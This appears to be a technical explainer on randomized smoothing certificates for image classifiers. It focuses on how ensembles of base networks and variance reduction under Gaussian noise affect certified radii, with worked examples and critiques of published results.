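# Ensembles and variance reduction for the base classifiers of randomized smoothing

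## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Neural networks that classify ordinary test images with high accuracy can still fail on images with adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the network predict a different class. Researchers have proposed many training methods to defend against these changes, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certificate, by contrast, guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction for a particular input.

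Randomized smoothing can certify the predictions of networks of any size or design, because it only needs to run them. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs a classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the perturbation that the result provably withstands. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard form of this guarantee. The classifier can be one network or an ensemble, a group of networks that give a joint answer. Horváth, Müller and colleagues argued for ensembles in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021).

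The method involves two classifiers. The base classifier, f, is the network or ensemble that runs on the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f predicts most often under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the noise level, the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the input (for an image, each color value of each pixel). The success probability, p_A, is the probability over the noise that f predicts the winning class. The certified radius is the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squares of the changes) within which no perturbation can change the prediction of g. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of L2 size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, the full range of a color value, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

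### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved that whenever p_A exceeds 1/2, g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the matching number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) is about 3. If the base classifier picks the winning class on 84% of noisy copies, the certified radius is therefore about one σ.

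The proof assumes only that the base classifier f assigns the winning class to a share p_A of the noisy copies of the input, so it must cover the worst such classifier. A perturbation δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ, which can lower that share. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, the share falls most for a classifier that divides the input space in two along a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the winning class has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) after the shift, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This probability stays above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and it is at least as high for any other base classifier with the same p_A.

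A second version of the theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class, p_B:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The one-sided formula follows from this two-sided one by assuming the worst case, in which the runner-up collects all the remaining probability, so that p_B = 1 − p_A. It can never give a larger radius. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.06, the two-sided radius is 1.42σ and the one-sided radius is 1.28σ. The gap matters more when the top class has a lower probability. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the one-sided formula certifies nothing, while the two-sided formula still gives a radius of 0.36σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) says the two-sided formula helps most at high noise levels, which spread the votes over many classes. Cohen and colleagues still used the one-sided formula in practice because they found that the leftover votes usually go to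 a single runner-up.

The theorem holds for any f, so an ensemble can replace a single network without changing the proof. It is also tight, in that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone. The true safe distance for a particular network may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which g never changes its answer, yet the theorem certifies a radius close to zero. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes such certificates as sound but not complete. A certificate at radius r rules out every successful attack within r, but a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the certified class may itself be wrong, because a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest change of class.

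### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling because it cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps.

1. Draw n₀ noise vectors, usually 100, run the base classifier on the noisy copies, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw n fresh noise vectors, usually 100,000, and count how many times the base classifier returns the guessed class. Call this count k.
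3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on the success probability that holds with confidence 1 − α. The failure probability α is usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds 1/2, put it into the one-sided formula in place of p_A and return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh draws because the class chosen in step 1 may have won partly by luck, and reusing the same draws would let that luck bias the bound. If step 1 picks the wrong class, that class has a probability of at most 1/2, so step 4 abstains with probability at least 1 − α.

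Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound for a count of successes. It is the value of p that solves

P(at least k successes in n draws, each with success probability p) = α.

If the true success probability were lower than this, a count of k or more would occur with probability below α. So with probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for the smoothed classifier. This takes about 100,000 runs of the base classifier per input. To reduce this computation, *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the outcome instead.

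Suppose the input is a photograph of a ship and σ is 0.5. In the first 100 draws the base classifier predicts "ship" 91 times, so "ship" is the guess. In the 100,000 fresh draws it predicts "ship" 90,000 times, a share of 0.900. The Clopper-Pearson bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.897, and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, so CERTIFY returns "ship" with a radius of 0.5 × 1.26, or about 0.63. If the success probability were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64, so with this many draws sampling error reduces the radius by only about 0.01.

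The same calculation for other counts shows how unevenly the radius responds (n = 100,000, α = 0.001):

| Draws won by the guessed class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,400 | 0.499 | abstains |
| 55,000 | 0.545 | 0.11σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

The bottom row shows the largest radius CERTIFY can report for the given n and α. When all n draws return the same class, the equation for the Clopper-Pearson bound reduces to pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 that is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. CERTIFY reports this radius even for a base classifier that never errs under noise, whose true radius is infinite. At the same α, the maximum grows slowly with the number of draws, from 2.46σ with 1,000 to 3.20σ with 10,000, 3.81σ with 100,000 and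 4.35σ with a million.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Two measures turn the radii of single inputs into a score for a classifier. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. An abstention counts as a failure, and so does a wrong label, however large its radius. At r = 0 the measure is simply the accuracy of the smoothed classifier. (Strictly speaking it is an approximate certified accuracy, since each certificate has a chance of up to α of being wrong, but Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible for small α.)

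Certified accuracy falls as the radius r grows, and it also depends on the noise level σ. More noise makes larger radii possible but makes the images harder to recognize. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 77% of test images at radius 0, 25% at 0.75, and none at 1.0 with σ = 0.25. With σ = 1.00, they certified 47% at radius 0, 28% at 0.75, and 22% at 1.0.

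These curves drop abruptly to zero at the ceiling. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.5 whose certified accuracy was 23% at radius 1.75 and zero at 2.00. The limit at that noise level is 3.8 × 0.5, or 1.9, so no base classifier could have done better at 2.00 without more draws.

Because the curves of two classifiers often cross, Zhai and colleagues also reported a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with zero for every misclassified or abstained input, and it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For example, suppose that on four test images CERTIFY labels the first two correctly with radii of 1.2 and 0.6, abstains on the third, and labels the fourth wrongly with a radius of 0.9. The ACR is (1.2 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45, and the certified accuracy at radius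 0.5 is 50%. ACR is now widely used, although Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that progress on easy inputs raises it far more than progress on hard ones.

### Training methods and the usual test setting

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images earns poor certificates. In an input space with many thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise practically never leaves an image close to where it started, so the noisy copies look unlike anything in a clean training set. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes a comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which certified accuracy drops sharply without noise in training. Four training methods recur in the work on ensembles:

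- Gaussian augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues used, adds noise of level σ to the training images and otherwise trains as usual.
- SmoothAdv adds adversarial training: at each step it searches for perturbations that mislead the smoothed classifier and trains on the perturbed images.
- MACER, from Zhai and colleagues, needs no attacks. It adds a penalty for correctly classified images whose estimated radius falls short of a target.
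- Consistency training, which Jeong and Shin introduced in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), adds a term that rewards the network for giving the same prediction on different noisy copies of an image.

Most experiments use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The base classifiers are usually residual networks, a standard image architecture. ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 are used for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, where the number in each name is its number of layers. Certification is slow, so many authors test on a subset. Horváth and colleagues took every 20th image of the CIFAR-10 test set and every 100th of ImageNet's, which gave 500 images from each. One percentage point of certified accuracy is then five images, so small differences between methods deserve some caution.

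### Why consistency under noise decides the radius

Once σ, n and α are fixed, the radius depends on the base classifier only through the count k. Accuracy on the clean image does not enter the calculation. Two base classifiers may both recognize the ship in the clean image, and both may give smoothed classifiers that predict "ship", but if one labels 90,000 of the noisy draws "ship" and the other labels 99,000, the second has a radius nearly twice as large.

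Φ⁻¹ also becomes very steep near 1. Raising the success probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.025σ to the radius, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.27σ, about eleven times as much. Sun and colleagues calculate that going from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as much as going from 0 to 0.76. Removing most of the remaining errors is therefore worthwhile even for a base classifier that errs on only one noisy copy in a hundred.

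Changing σ or the number of draws does not avoid this. A higher σ multiplies the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. An image with a success probability of 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58, and doubling σ increases the radius only if the success probability stays above about 0.88. More draws can at best raise the lower bound to the true p_A. For the ship, unlimited sampling would have added 0.01 to the radius.

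The remaining task is to make the base classifier misclassify fewer noisy draws. A network picks the class with the highest score, and the right class's margin over a rival is its score minus the rival's. Noise changes the scores, so the margin varies from draw to draw. Even when the average margin is well above zero, a margin with high variance will sometimes fall below zero, and the right class then loses a vote. Horváth and colleagues therefore look for a base classifier whose scores have low variance under noise. The four training methods aim to reduce this variance within a single network, but they can only reduce it to a limited extent. Averaging the scores of several networks can cancel part of the remaining variation.

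## What is averaged and what the certificate covers

For each input, a network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. An ensemble can combine its members before this step, after it, or once each member has picked a class. Horváth and colleagues write these options as one formula:

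f̄(x) = w₁γ(f₁(x)) + … + w_kγ(f_k(x)).

Here f₁ to f_k are the logits of the k members, w₁ to w_k are their weights (often 1/k each), and γ is the processing applied to each member's logits before the sum. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest total.

### Four ways to combine the members

- Logit averaging adds up the raw logits, so γ changes nothing.
- Probability averaging applies softmax to each member first.
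- Hard voting gives 1 to each member's top class and 0 to all others, so the sum counts votes.
- A max-margin ensemble adds nothing up. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, define it, it returns the prediction of the one member whose top class has the largest lead over its runner-up.

Logit averaging and probability averaging are both soft averaging, which accounts for each member's confidence. The four rules can give different results on the same input. The table shows three cases with two classes and three equally weighted members. The brackets give the ensemble's probability or vote for the true class.

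| Members' probabilities for the true class | Logit averaging | Probability averaging | Hard voting | Max-margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 | right (0.70) | right (0.62) | wrong (1 of 3) | right |
| 0.999, 0.20, 0.20 | right (0.80) | wrong (0.47) | wrong (1 of 3) | right |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.80 | right (0.55) | right (0.57) | right (2 of 3) | wrong |

In the top row, two members slightly favor the wrong class and outvote a member that is nearly certain of the right one. In the middle row, the two soft rules give different predictions because logits have no upper limit. Raising a member's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to that probability but 2.3 to the gap between its logits, so one very confident member can dominate a logit average. In the bottom row, the most confident member is wrong, and a max-margin ensemble outputs its prediction.

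The choice of rule has mattered little in practice. Horváth and colleagues compared three of the rules on CIFAR-10 with ten ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.25. With Gaussian augmentation, a single network had an ACR of 0.450, while logit averaging gave 0.541, probability averaging 0.540 and hard voting 0.529. With consistency training, the single network had 0.546, and the three rules gave 0.583, 0.584 and 0.574. Hard voting kept roughly three quarters or more of the gain in both cases. It was more accurate than logit averaging by two images in 500 at radius 0, but less accurate at radius 0.75, by seven images with Gaussian augmentation and five with consistency training. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining several networks' decisions on each noisy copy, and a small part from using their confidence. Horváth and colleagues chose logit averaging for its simplicity.

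The max-margin rule performs about as well as equal-weight probability averaging. Yang and colleagues compared the two using three ResNet-110 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation, and the certified accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at any radius. Their theory predicts that averaging does better when perturbations that fool one member tend not to fool the others, and that the max-margin rule does better when such perturbations tend to fool the others too.

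### Averaging before or after smoothing

An ensemble for randomized smoothing must also settle the order of two operations. It can combine the members on each noisy copy and then summarize over the noise, or it can smooth each member separately and combine the results. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers via Weighted Model Ensembling*, introduced an ensemble called SWEEN, which averages members' probabilities with weights learned from data. They point out that for averaged probabilities the order makes no difference:

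E[w₁f₁(x + ε) + … + w_kf_k(x + ε)] = w₁E[f₁(x + ε)] + … + w_kE[f_k(x + ε)].

In this identity, f₁ to f_k are the members' probabilities, and E is the average over the noise. Smoothing here averages probabilities, whereas CERTIFY counts how often each class is the top class. The radius theorem also holds for averaged probabilities, with the average probability of the winning class in place of p_A.

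The identity cannot explain why ensembles get larger certificates. The argument for this does not come from Liu and colleagues. Let p₁ to p_k be the members' smoothed probabilities for the true class of some image. By the identity, the ensemble's smoothed probability is their weighted mean, which is never larger than the largest of them. So on every image, at least one member has a one-sided radius at least as large as the ensemble's.

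A similar bound holds for the ACR. An image contributes σh(p) to it, where h(p) = max(0, Φ⁻¹(p)). This function is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. It is flat up to p = 1/2, and from there it follows Φ⁻¹, which keeps getting steeper toward p = 1. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

h(w₁p₁ + … + w_kp_k) ≤ w₁h(p₁) + … + w_kh(p_k).

Multiplying by σ and averaging over the test set shows that the ensemble's ACR is at most the weighted mean of its members' ACRs, and so at most that of the best member. For instance, two members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have radii of 1.28σ and 0.25σ, which average 0.77σ. Their average probability is 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.67σ.

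The bound applies only to exact averages over the noise. With a finite number of draws, an ensemble's average may fluctuate less than a member's and so allow a tighter confidence bound, but this can only recover what was lost to sampling error.

It also needs the one-sided radius. Suppose two networks both give the true class a probability of 0.45. One gives 0.50 to "cat" and 0.05 to "truck", and the other does the reverse. Both are wrong, so both have a radius of zero. Their average puts 0.45 on the true class and 0.275 on each wrong class, and the two-sided formula then certifies 0.24σ. Averaging can help this way when members confuse the true class with different wrong classes.

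Certified accuracy at a given radius can also rise. If one network has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 on two images and another has 0.4 and 0.9, each certifies one of the two images, with an ACR of 0.64σ. Averaging the networks gives 0.65 on both images, so both receive a radius of 0.39σ. Certified accuracy at radius 0.3σ rises from 50% to 100%, while the ACR falls to 0.39σ.

### Choosing a class on each noisy copy

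Ensembles raise the ACR in experiments because they pick a top class on each noisy copy before CERTIFY counts the predictions. Picking the top class is not linear, so the identity no longer applies.

If three networks each classify 80% of the noisy copies correctly, with independent errors, smoothing them separately and averaging their vote shares leaves the share at 0.80 and the radius at 0.84σ. A majority vote on each copy is instead correct when all three networks are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). This raises the share to 0.896 and the radius to 1.26σ, which is 50% larger.

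The improvement in this example depends on the networks making errors independently. If all three err on the same copies, the majority is still right on 80% of them. If their errors always come in pairs, two networks are wrong together on 30% of the copies, and the radius shrinks to 0.52σ. Voting also lowers accuracy when each network is wrong more often than right. Three independent networks that are each right on 40% of the copies give a majority that is right on only 35%.

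In what Yang and colleagues call "ensemble before smoothing," the whole ensemble serves as the base classifier for smoothing. It combines its members' outputs on x + ε into one predicted class, using either weighted averaging or the max-margin rule.

Yang and colleagues adopted it as a practical stand-in for averaged probabilities. Their theory of robust ensembles requires members whose gradients change slowly, and averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise guarantees this. But certifying through that theory would mean estimating gradients, which takes a number of samples proportional to the number of input coordinates. They therefore treat the ensemble's vote share as roughly equal to its average probability. If this were exact for the ensemble and for every member, the bound above would rule out any gain in ACR. If the three networks in the example are always fully confident,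 the ensemble's vote share is 0.896 and its average probability is 0.80. The approximation can suggest what to train for, but the certificate must be computed from the counts, and Yang and colleagues compute their radii by sampling the ensemble's predictions.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the ordinary certificate applies to such an ensemble as long as its members and weights are fixed. Each noise draw yields one success or one failure, however many networks run on it. Ten members and 100,000 draws require a million network runs, but the Clopper-Pearson bound must use n = 100,000 because the ten votes on one draw are not independent trials. Liu and colleagues count 10,010,000 runs to certify one image with 100 members.

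### Why the members must share a noise draw

All members have to see the same noisy copy. The theorem concerns a single Gaussian noise vector added to a single input. If each of the k members received its own noise vector, the ensemble's prediction would depend on k noisy copies, which together form a point with k times as many coordinates. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts all k copies by δ, and the combined shift has length √k‖δ‖. Applied to this larger point, the theorem bounds the combined shift, so the radius for the image itself is only

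R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√k.

Ignoring the factor √k produces false certificates. For example, if a network divides the input space along a flat boundary and an image lies 0.84σ from it, the network classifies 80% of the noisy versions of the image correctly, and its true radius is 0.84σ. An ensemble of three copies of this network has the same true radius. With a shared noise draw, the copies always agree, so the success probability stays at 0.80 and the certificate at 0.84σ. With separate draws, their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of 1.26σ. This certificate is false, because a shift of 0.85σ across the boundary still changes the prediction. Dividing by √3 gives a valid radius of 0.73σ, which is smaller than the radius from using the network once.

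Members can use separate noise draws when the aim is only to estimate each member's average probabilities, because the identity holds regardless of how the members' noise is related. Liu and colleagues do this in the formula for fitting SWEEN's weights.

### Whether SWEEN certifies individual inputs

Horváth and colleagues declined to compare their results numerically with SWEEN. They object that SWEEN, by Liu and colleagues, does not account for the confidence of the sampling or correct for multiple tests. They conclude that it supports only statements about robustness over a data distribution, not high-confidence certificates for individual inputs.

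One of SWEEN's theorems considers ensembles whose members are drawn at random from a training procedure. It shows that, with enough members, some choice of weights very probably brings the expected certified radius close to the best that any mixture of such networks can reach. This radius is an average over the data distribution, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular image.

In the experiments, however, Liu and colleagues report certifying their models with CERTIFY, the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.001. This matches their figure of 700,700 network runs to certify one image with seven members, since each member runs on 100 draws to guess the class and 100,000 to compute the bound. Used this way, the algorithm gives each image its own certificate with 99.9% confidence. Claiming that all certificates in a test set hold at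 once would require a correction for multiple tests, which CERTIFY does not make for single networks either. SWEEN's optional early exit, which skips some members on easy noisy copies, does not invalidate the certificate, because the shortened ensemble still assigns a fixed class to every noisy copy.

The size of the gains also suggests that Liu and colleagues counted top classes. At σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, their seven-member ensemble reached an ACR of 0.678, while the best member had 0.574. Averaged probabilities could not have produced an ACR above the best member's, apart from sampling effects. (This is not quite a proof, since the bound compares averaged probabilities with averaged probabilities, and a single member's count can differ from its average.)

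The objection of Horváth and colleagues therefore seems too strong for SWEEN's reported certificates, but it touches on a real mismatch. SWEEN's theorems describe a classifier that averages probabilities over the noise, while the certificates apply to one that picks a class on each noisy copy of the input.

### Why members' certificates cannot simply be reused

SWEEN and the ensembles of Yang and colleagues certify the ensemble as a whole. A cascade instead certifies each member separately. It runs the members in a fixed order and returns the prediction and certificate of the first member certified at the required radius. If there is none, it returns the last member's prediction without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this scheme is unsound, because the cascade's prediction can change within the certified radius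 even when every member's own certificates are correct.

Their counterexample needs two members, A and B, and two inputs, x and x′, within the radius of each other. At x, A has no certificate and B has one for class y, so the cascade returns y as certified. At x′, A has a certificate for a different class y′, so the cascade returns y′ without evaluating B. B's certificate at x is correct, because B still predicts y at x′, but it does not cover a change in which member determines the cascade's output.

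This can happen even in one dimension. Let the radius be 1. A predicts "cat" above −0.5 and "dog" below it, while B predicts "dog" below 1.2 and "cat" above it. At 0, A predicts "cat" but is only 0.5 from its boundary, so it has no certificate. B predicts "dog" and is 1.2 from its boundary, so the cascade returns "dog" with a certificate. At 0.8, A is 1.3 from its boundary, so the cascade returns A's prediction, "cat".

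Mangal and colleagues tested how much this matters for real networks by attacking cascades that Wong and colleagues had built in 2018 from deterministically certified networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one cascade classified 96% of the test images correctly with a supposed certificate. The attack found a counterexample for 89% of those images and left the cascade right on 11% of the test set. The best single member had valid certificates on 96% of the test set. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the attack broke 3% to 18% of the supposed certificates. In all seven CIFAR-10 cascades, accuracy under attack stayed above the best member's certified accuracy. The surviving certificates are still not guarantees, because a stronger attack might break more of them.

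Members' separate certificates can support a sound vote if the voting rule allows for the worst case. In the rule given by Mangal and colleagues, each member votes for its predicted class, and the vote is certified if the member has a certificate for that prediction. The ensemble certifies the winner only if its certified votes outnumber any rival's certified votes plus all uncertified votes. Uncertified votes count against the winner because those members might all switch to the same rival within the radius. In a thought experiment with three members that each certify 50 of 100 images, the vote certifies 75, provided that the members' certified images overlap in the right pattern. On realistic datasets, Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to achieve.

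Even when it is sound, this kind of vote loses the benefit of combining the networks' decisions on each noisy copy. If three smoothed networks agree on the class and each has a radius of 0.84σ, voting can certify at most 0.84σ, because none of them has a certificate beyond that distance. The failure probability also rises to as much as 3α, since the result relies on three sampled certificates. If the same three networks make independent errors, ensembling them before smoothing certifies 1.26σ with a failure probability of at most α.

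## Variance under noise and the correlation between networks

Networks with the same architecture and training data make errors that are correlated but not identical. Horváth and colleagues built a statistical model of the margin to work out how much averaging such networks helps.

### The clean part and the noise part of a logit

The model describes one fixed image x and many networks that differ only in their random seed. It splits each network's logits on a noisy copy into two parts:

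logits on x + ε = clean part + noise part.

The clean part is the network's output on the original image. It varies with the seed, which sets the initial weights and the random choices made during training. Its mean over seeds is c, a vector with one entry per class. The noise part is the change in the output that ε causes, and it varies between noise draws.

Horváth and colleagues assume that the noise part has a mean of zero. This holds if the network is locally linear, meaning that its logits change linearly with small changes in the input, because noise that is symmetric around zero then moves each logit up and down equally. They also assume that the two parts are independent, since one reflects training as a whole and the other the network's behavior close to x.

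Call the winning class 1 and a rival i. The margin is zᵢ = y₁ − yᵢ, where y₁ and yᵢ are the two logits. Its mean is μᵢ = c₁ − cᵢ, and its variance is the sum of a noise variance and a seed variance:

Var(zᵢ) = s_p² + s_c².

Both s_p² and s_c² have the form Var(y₁) + Var(yᵢ) − 2Cov(y₁, yᵢ), taken over noise draws for s_p² and over training seeds for s_c². The covariance matters because noise that raises both logits equally leaves the margin unchanged. If each logit has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the margin's variance is 0.2.

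### How much variance remains after averaging

Averaging the members' logits also averages their margins, so the mean margin stays at μᵢ. The variance depends on how strongly the members vary together. Horváth and colleagues assume that the covariances between two members' logits are those within one network multiplied by a factor ζ between 0 and 1, with separate factors for the noise part (ζ_p) and the clean part (ζ_c). Because a margin is a difference of logits, the same factor applies to margins. If each member's margin has variance s², any two members' margins have covariance ζs².

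The variance of a sum of k margins contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Averaging divides the sum by k, and therefore its variance by k²:

Var(average margin) = [ks² + k(k − 1)ζs²]/k² = s² × (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

The remaining fraction can also be written as ζ + (1 − ζ)/k. The variation that members share, ζ, does not depend on the number of members, while the rest shrinks as 1/k. Whatever the value of ζ, two members remove half of the variance that an unlimited number would remove, three remove two thirds, and ten remove 90%.

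This kind of result predates randomized smoothing. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh studied a classifier's added error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest rate any classifier could reach. They showed that averaging N unbiased classifiers can divide the added error by N if the classifiers' errors are uncorrelated, and they derived how correlation changes this reduction. Horváth and colleagues apply similar mathematics to a single image, which lets them separate the randomness of training from the randomness of the noise.

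Both factors were estimated from 50 ResNet-20 networks trained with Gaussian augmentation, using one randomly chosen image at σ = 0.25. The median ratio of the covariance between networks to the covariance within a network was about 0 for the clean part (ζ_c) and 0.82 for the noise part (ζ_p). The networks' clean outputs varied independently, but a given noise draw moved the logits of different networks in much the same way. With these values, an unlimited ensemble would remove all of the seed variance but only 18% of the noise variance. A blog post from ETH SRI Lab, the research group that developed the model, describes ζ as "a small constant", which fits ζ_c but not ζ_p.

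### From variance to radius

With two classes and a Gaussian margin of mean μ and standard deviation s, the winning class gets the vote with probability P(z > 0) = Φ(μ/s). Putting this into the one-sided formula gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(μ/s)) = σμ/s.

Averaging leaves μ unchanged and multiplies s by the square root of (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k. The radius therefore grows by the inverse of that square root:

| Members | ζ = 0 | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0.82 |
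| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.41 | 1.10 |

For the photograph of the ship, a success probability of 0.90 at σ = 0.5 gave a radius of 0.64 before accounting for sampling error. An ensemble of ten such networks with correlation ζ = 0.5 would raise the success probability to 0.96 and the radius to 0.86. With ζ = 0.82, the success probability would rise only to 0.92 and the radius to 0.70.

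For linear classifiers, the extra radius comes from averaging, which shortens the gradient of the margin. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, give the success probability of a linear two-class model as Φ(margin/(σ × gradient length)), where the gradient points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest. The standard deviation of the margin is therefore σ times the gradient length. In the radius formula σ cancels, leaving the margin divided by the gradient length, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. When linear members are averaged, the parts of their gradients that disagree cancel out. This shortens the ensemble's gradient but leaves its mean margin unchanged, so the boundary moves farther away. The angle between the members' gradients determines both how much cancels and ζ_p.

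With more classes, the margins over all rival classes must be positive at once. Horváth and colleagues compute the probability of this by integrating the joint distribution of the margins over the region where all are positive. They cannot simply multiply the probabilities for separate rivals, because the margins are correlated. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries with different rivals are far from perpendicular in practice.

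If every mean margin is positive and all the spreads shrink by the same factor, the radius grows by at least the two-class factor and can grow by more. For example, if two rivals have independent margins, each with a mean one standard deviation above zero, the success probability is 0.84² = 0.71 and the radius is 0.55σ. Five members with ζ = 0.82 reduce each standard deviation enough to raise a two-class radius by 8%. With these two rivals, the same reduction raises the success probability to 0.74 and the radius to 0.64σ, an increase in radius of about 18%.

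### A bound without the Gaussian assumption

Horváth and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any distribution of the margins. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a value t or more standard deviations from the mean to 1/t². A margin with a positive mean μᵢ must fall by at least μᵢ for the winning class to lose to rival i. This has a probability of at most sᵢ(k)²/μᵢ², where sᵢ(k)² is the variance left after averaging k members. Adding up the probabilities for all rivals gives

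p_A ≥ 1 − Σᵢ sᵢ(k)²/μᵢ².

The bound on the error probability shrinks in proportion to the variance. Ten members with ζ = 0.5 reduce both by 45%. ETH SRI Lab writes that the success probability approaches 1 "quadratically as the variance is reduced", but the bound is quadratic in the standard deviation, not the variance.

The bound is loose. With two classes and a mean margin of two standard deviations, it guarantees a success probability of 0.75 and a radius of 0.67σ, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.977 and 2σ. With nine rival classes, each at a mean margin of three standard deviations, it guarantees nothing. CERTIFY also could not use the bound, because the true means and variances are unknown.

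A rising lower bound also does not prove that the success probability rises. Suppose each member's margin is +1 on 90% of the noisy copies and −8 on the rest, independently of the other members. The mean margin is +0.1, but averaging two members lowers the success probability from 0.90 to 0.81, because one bad margin outweighs one good one. With enough members, the average settles near +0.1 and the success probability approaches 1. For Gaussian margins with a positive mean, reducing the variance always raises the success probability.

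### Which variance affects a certificate

A certificate applies to particular networks with fixed weights, so their clean outputs are fixed and only the noise is random. For a single network with clean margin m, the two-class radius is σm/s_p, which involves only the noise variance. Horváth and colleagues, however, use the sum of both variances to calculate the success probability, so their result averages over possible trained networks as well as noise draws.

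Suppose the clean margin for some image has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across training seeds, and the noise standard deviation is also 1. A network with a clean margin of 0 has no certificate, while networks with margins of 1 and 2 have radii of 1σ and 2σ. Averaging the success probability over all seeds gives Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, which corresponds to a radius of 0.71σ. But the mean radius of the individual networks is 1.08σ, counting those that get the image wrong as zero.

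A very large ensemble with ζ_c = 0 and ζ_p = 0.82 has a clean margin of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.91, and a radius of 1.10σ. This radius is 56% larger than the seed-averaged figure of 0.71σ, 10% larger than the radius of a network whose clean margin is exactly average, and only 2% larger than the mean radius of single networks.

Using their estimated parameters and 1,000 noise draws, Horváth and colleagues calculate that going from one network to 50 raises the expected certified radius by 191%, far more than using the same computation for extra draws. By the two-class formula, the reduction in noise variance accounts for only about 10%, so most of the increase must come from the seed variance. The 191% figure describes the success probability averaged over training runs, so it does not measure the gain over a typical trained network.

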